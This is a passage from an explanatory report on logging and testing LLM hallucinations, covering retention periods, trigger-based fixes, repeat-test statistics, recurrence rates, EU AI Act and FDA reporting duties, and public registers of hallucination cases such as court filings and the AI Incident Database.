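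Retention periods limit how late an investigation can start. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. An organisation with such an agreement has to keep its own copies to be able to rerun a case.

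Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. They also suggest longer periods for riskier uses, such as financial decisions. For a hallucination log, this could mean deleting most conversations after 30 days but copying a conversation into the archive as soon as someone reports it. Conversation IDs can make this easy. OpenAI users can include one with a complaint so that the company can find the matching logs.

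Staff may not report errors if doing so makes them look careless. The clerk who found the underpayment, for example, might have approved similar applications earlier. NIST suggests protecting whistleblowers who report violations of the law or risks to public safety, but that would not cover most hallucinations. An organisation could go further by recording the reporter's role instead of their name, and by keeping the log out of staff appraisals. The "owner" field should name the person who will fix the problem, whether or not they caused it.

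### Matching triggers to fixes

*Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, by Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues, lists common kinds of hallucination in work at EY, a global accounting and consulting firm. It recommends fixes for each kind, but these are proposals without measured results.

The list sorts errors mainly by what they look like, which can lead to the wrong fix. The permit fee would come under invented numbers and miscalculations, where the recommended fixes include calculators, database queries and automatic checks. A calculator would not have helped, and a database query could have timed out just as the file did. The more useful advice, to abstain if something is missing, appears under answers that refer to attachments that don't exist.

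Sorting by tested trigger avoids this problem. The table below uses some of EY's suggestions, including expiry dates for documents and checks that a named thing exists. The other pairings are inferences from the evidence on each trigger.

| Tested trigger | Fix to try first | Related case to test |
|---|---|---|
| A file failed to load | Have the software stop and report the failure | A file that loads only in part |
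| A tool timed out or refused the request | Retry, then tell the user that the data is unavailable | An empty result with no error message |
| The output format has no way to report a gap | Add a "no data" value | Other formats that the product uses |
| The search returned a near-match | Label each document with the people and cases it covers, and check whether the context is sufficient | A question that the document does answer |
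| The document was out of date | Give documents expiry dates | A question asked just after a document expires |
| The event came after the training cutoff | Add search results or a current document | An event shortly before the cutoff |
| The request named something that does not exist | Check the name against a trusted list | A real but obscure name |
| The model could not recall a rare fact | Retrieve the fact, or have the model abstain | A well-known fact of the same kind |

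Fine-tuning the model to fill in missing rare facts can teach it to guess about other things.

Changing the hidden instructions is often the quickest fix. In September 2024, Anthropic changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's instructions to cover questions about events after its training cutoff. It told the model never to call such events unverified or rumours, and just to tell the user its cutoff date. Ezell and colleagues think the model's earlier replies may have confused people.

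Instructions are less reliable than software changes because the model may not follow them. In the permit example, the assistant still invented some fees when instructed to report missing files. The software fix, when it applies, prevents the question from reaching the model.

### Turning an entry into a repeat test

A log entry already has most of what a test needs: the input, the condition that caused the error and the evidence for marking an answer. For the permit fee error, the office would switch off the file server in a test copy of the product, ask the question and check automatically for a dollar figure. The test has to run the whole product because the fault was partly in the software, so testing the model alone would not show whether the fix works.

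Each test also needs a matching case in which the data is present. An assistant that answers every question with the permit desk's phone number would never invent a fee, but it would be useless. The office should therefore require a reply that states no fee when the fee schedule is missing, and the answer "$185" when the schedule is present. Someone has to update the expected amount when the fee changes.

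Before relying on a test, the office should run it on the old version of the product to confirm that it detects the error. A single clean rerun after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked.

If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

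| Clean runs, no errors | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When every run is clean, a common shortcut for finding the upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of runs, which gives 3% for 100 runs. The Wilson interval gives 3.7% because it allows for error in both directions rather than only one.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the software saves its first answer and returns it 99 more times, the office has done only one run. Setting the temperature to zero causes a similar problem, since the model may give nearly the same answer each time. The test should use the product's normal settings and a new conversation for every run.

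The 3% limit also applies only to the wording that the office tested. In the permit example, all 100 runs of "How much is a fence permit?" were clean, but two other wordings still failed. The office found those two by testing 20 wordings five times each.

Repeating the same wording shows little about how other wordings will perform. Suppose the office makes its second fix, tries 20 new wordings five times each and finds no errors in the 100 runs. Up to 14% of possible wordings could still fail, because the test covered only 20 of them. Trying 100 wordings once each would be better and would lower the limit on the average error rate to about 3%. This works only if the wordings are typical of what residents ask, so the office should draw them at random from real requests where it can. Wordings that staff invent may be too similar to one another.

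Other conditions can vary too. A schedule that loads without its last page would pass a check for whether the file arrived, but the fence permit might be on the missing page. The office could also ask about a deck or a shed, ask in Spanish, or ask partway through a longer conversation.

The office should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the hidden instructions or the file-loading software. If the provider can update the model without notice, the office also needs to run the tests on a schedule.

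### Measuring recurrence in use

The recurrence rate is how often a logged hallucination, or one of the same kind, happens again under the same conditions. Repeat tests estimate it in advance, and checks on real requests measure it in use. For the permit fee, the rate is the number of false answers divided by the number of requests for which the schedule failed to load.

Dividing by all requests would not distinguish between having fewer failed loads and having fewer false answers per failed load. Suppose a new file server reduces failed loads from 100 a month to 10, and false answers from those requests fall from 60 to 6. Residents are much better off, but the recurrence rate is still 60%, so each failed load is as likely to produce a false answer as before. If the office instead keeps the old server and makes the assistant abstain when a load fails, failed loads will stay at 100 and the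 recurrence rate will fall. The log should track both the number of failed loads and the recurrence rate.

A low recurrence rate can still matter in a busy service. With 100 failed loads a month, a 3% rate would mean about three invented fees, so the office might want more than 100 test runs before closing the entry.

### Whether logging reduces hallucination

The case for keeping a log rests on reasoning and on practice in other industries. Ezell and colleagues point to aviation, healthcare and industrial operations, where formal reporting systems collect data on accidents and near-misses so that investigators can find causes and correct them. NIST expects documentation to help people trace harm to its source. Ezell and colleagues, NIST, and Shoeibi and colleagues provide no before-and-after figures showing that hallucinations recur less often when a log is kept.

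The argument for keeping a log is still fairly strong when the organisation controls the trigger. If reruns show that a missing file causes most of the invented fees, and a repeat test shows that a fix prevents them, the office has good evidence for that fix. It is less clear that a log is worth the time across a whole organisation, since staff might spend hours recording errors they cannot reproduce or fix.

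A simple before-and-after comparison would not settle this, because a new model version can make far fewer errors than the last, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. An organisation that started a log in the same month as such an upgrade could easily credit the log with the improvement.

A better test would introduce the log for a randomly chosen half of an organisation's assistants and randomly check answers from both halves in the same way. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1% would take at least 2,300 checked answers from each half, and more if the assistants differ a lot from one another.

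## Legal duties to keep records, and public registers of cases

The law rarely requires organisations to log hallucinations. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a general duty, but its record-keeping provisions do not apply yet. Public registers list some hallucinations, but seldom with enough detail to identify what triggered them.

### The EU AI Act

The Act's main record-keeping duties cover "high-risk" systems. These are either safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or stand-alone systems for listed uses, including recruitment, education and policing. A tool that helps a judge research the law is high-risk, but a lawyer's chatbot is not, even if it invents a case. An assistant that only answers questions about fence permits probably isn't either.

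The provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Duty | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for products |
| Keeping the logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Providers and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | Same dates |
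| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Providers collect and analyse data on how the system performs | On paper, since 2 August 2026 |
| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | Providers report to the authorities within 15 days of learning of an incident | On paper, since 2 August 2026 |
| Incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | Developers document serious incidents and report them without undue delay | Since 2 August 2025 |

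Article 73 requires a provider to report as soon as it establishes a likely link between its system and the incident, and within 15 days at most. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause, which helps preserve the conditions for a rerun.

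Article 12 is less helpful to an investigator. It requires logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, but it lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For other systems, it does not mention the prompt, the retrieved passages or the model version. A provider could probably comply with a log that has too little detail to reproduce a hallucination.

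In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for the makers of recruitment tools. A company that builds such a tool on someone else's model is responsible for the tool's compliance, even though the model's developer may hold technical information that the company needs.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

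The high-risk rules, including the duties to produce and keep logs, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

It is harder to tell when the duties on monitoring and incident reporting, in Articles 72 and 73, start to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, says the delay applies only to Chapter III of the Act. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which the amended text, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, leaves under the general start date of 2 August 2026.

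But Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" have been postponed. Therefore, probably no provider will have to report under Article 73 until December 2027. This is an inference from the text, but it fits another deadline in the European Union's amending regulation, which gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans. That would be late if providers already needed the plans.

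The Act covers a high-risk system released before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool that a company released in 2026 and never redesigned could therefore stay exempt indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Only the duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models clearly applies now. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, can also order the companies it supervises to keep any data it needs to check their compliance, and can fine those that refuse. Its powers cover most products whose maker also developed the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. Such an order could preserve conversations that a company would otherwise delete after 30 days, but only once the AI Office has taken an interest.

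### Medical devices in the United States

Federal regulations already require American makers of medical devices to report certain incidents to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A manufacturer has 30 days to report that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm to the public. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

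Suppose an AI program that reconstructs scans erases a tumour, but a radiologist notices because the tumour is visible on an older scan, and the patient is unharmed. The manufacturer would probably have to report the malfunction if it knew about it, but it might not find out, because hospitals don't have to report malfunctions, only deaths and serious injuries. Federal law also excludes some software for clinicians from the definition of a device, so these rules may not cover a tool that summarises patients' notes.

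A January 2025 FDA draft covers AI-enabled device software, and a December 2024 FDA document explains how a manufacturer can get planned changes to a model approved in advance. Both are guidance. They describe what the FDA recommends, and a manufacturer can meet the legal requirements in another way. Alshahrani and Behzad therefore go too far when they write that the two documents make managing hallucinations an obligation throughout a product's life.

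### Errors that someone catches in time

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Suppose a recruitment tool fails to read the second page of a CV and states that the applicant has no degree. If a recruiter spots the error, it is not a serious incident. If the applicant is rejected because of the error, it still may not be one unless the rejection also broke a law, such as the ban on discrimination. The same fault could affect every applicant with a two-page CV.

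The best-known argument for reporting such near misses comes from aviation. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on the way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976, the United States set up a national system for reporting near misses. NASA runs the system so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to their regulator, and it removes names from the reports. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. The system has since received more than 2 million reports.

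Organisations that use AI are in a similar position to those airlines. Thousands of them may rely on the same model, but only the organisation that keeps an internal log can use it to avoid known problems. Aviation's safety record does not prove that reporting would reduce hallucinations, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades.

Reporting has worked less well in medicine. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. The systems probably captured an even smaller share of near misses.

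A duty to report every caught error would also produce an unmanageable number of reports. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, and conservatively estimates that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated, or about 400 a day. Alshahrani and Behzad cite studies of AI that looks for nodules on chest X-rays, in which the false-positive rate was 5.8% to 27.6% before review and 2.4% to 12.6% after radiologists had checked the results. Hospitals would spend much of their time on reports if they had to file one for every false alarm a radiologist dismissed.

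A useful report must also include the prompt, which may contain a patient's history or a client's secrets. And a company that describes a known fault in writing creates evidence for anyone who later sues. Admitting an error may sometimes reduce a court's penalty. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, a US appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 over hallucinated material in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. But the court had already found those errors, and a company has less reason to come forward about an error nobody has noticed.

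A narrow duty to report seems better than a general one. The American test for device malfunctions is a good model, because it requires a report only when the malfunction would be likely to cause serious harm if it happened again. Combined with NASA-style confidentiality, a similar rule could spread warnings about dangerous triggers without requiring a report for every minor error, such as a wrong date. Random checks are a better way to measure these less serious errors.

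### Charlotin's database of court cases

The largest public collection of hallucination cases consists of court cases. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, as Robert (2026) explains in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

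Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few cases, at Charlotin's discretion, in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Each entry gives the court, the date, the type of person who used AI, the tool, the kind of false material and the outcome, including any fine. The database has no column for the prompt, the model version or the data that was missing.

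Even the tool is usually unknown. In data Vaquill downloaded in October 2026, the tool was listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 (79%) of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. Most US entries, 885 of 1,492, concern people representing themselves.

Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, noted 116 cases in May 2025. Social Science Space reported a total of 719 by mid-December, and Robert reported 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

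The reported figure of 1,598 US cases by June 2026 is almost certainly a worldwide total from mid-June. It cannot be a US count, because Vaquill counted only 1,492 US entries four months later. TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives a worldwide total of 1,545 on 4 June, and freeCodeCamp gives 1,633 for late June.

### What the growth shows

The count can rise without AI tools hallucinating more often, because more people are using them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so no one can calculate an error rate from the database.

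The count may now be growing more slowly. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, which is plausible, but part of it is probably due to a delay in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database held about 700 in January, according to freeCodeCamp, so more than 200 older cases must have been added since. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way.

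Charlotin told Robert that there were not "that many cases, all things considered". The database can't show whether this is true, because it includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. The audit of scientific references shows how much more a systematic search can find, and it found that journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of the false references. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations* (2026) attributes to Oliver Roberts a proposal to require US courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would make the count of sanctions more complete but would still miss false citations that nobody noticed.

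Counts also depend on which cases are included. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, lists 100 entries for the United Kingdom, 64% of which involve people representing themselves. Some entries are suspected or disputed cases, and Lee warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that a narrower search by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in published judgments from 2026, including undisclosed AI use as well as invented law.

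### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database covers AI failures of every kind, not just hallucinations. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. The database accepts events that nearly caused harm as well as those that did, so its definition of an incident is broader than the AI Act's.

Each entry has a number, title, date, short description, links to the reports, and the names of the organisations and systems involved. Incident 1375, dated February 2026, concerns OpenAI's reported failure to alert police to a user's violent chats before a school shooting in Canada. Incident numbers go up to at least 1,375, but not every incident involves a hallucination.

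News articles seldom include the full prompt, the model's settings or the files it received, so entries based on them usually lack these details too. The database is much more useful for learning what kinds of failure have happened elsewhere than for working out why a particular answer was false.

### What the public record reveals about triggers

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an unusually well-documented case from 2023, a New York court fined lawyers $5,000 for citing non-existent decisions. According to Charlotin's entry, the lawyers were opposing an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim, and used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six invented decisions. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these, Mata's lawyers submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge found that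 they had acted in bad faith, and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge named on an invented opinion.

The database entry does not include the prompts, but the judge's opinion quotes several. One of the lawyers told ChatGPT to "provide case law" for his argument and later to "show me more cases". The judge wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up".

This suggests two possible triggers. The context did not include the text of real decisions, and the lawyer worded the request as a demand for cases, without allowing that there might be none. The limited subscription explains why the lawyer turned to a chatbot, but it is not a trigger because it was not part of the request.

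An investigator could have separated the two by rerunning the exchange, first with the original wording and real decisions supplied, then without the decisions and with the question "Are there any cases that support this?" The court had no reason to do this because it was judging the lawyers' conduct. OpenAI has long since replaced the model.

Some later cases are less well documented. A British prosecutor cited an invented precedent to the High Court in 2026, and the judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI 'hallucinations' in court* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian's understanding that the precedent came from an AI response to an internet search. This identifies the type of tool, but not the prosecutor's query or the pages the search found.

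Consulting firms have had similar failures outside court. In June 2026, Hale wrote in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a KPMG publication about AI contained many hallucinations. Earlier, the Australian government had paid Deloitte Australia about A$440,000 to review a system that enforces welfare rules. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that the published review cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee, and a corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o.

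Most entries in Charlotin's database do not name the model. Here it is known to be GPT-4o, but it is not known whether GPT-4o had the judgment in its context when it produced the quotation. If the judgment was missing, that may have been the trigger; otherwise, the model misused a source it already had.
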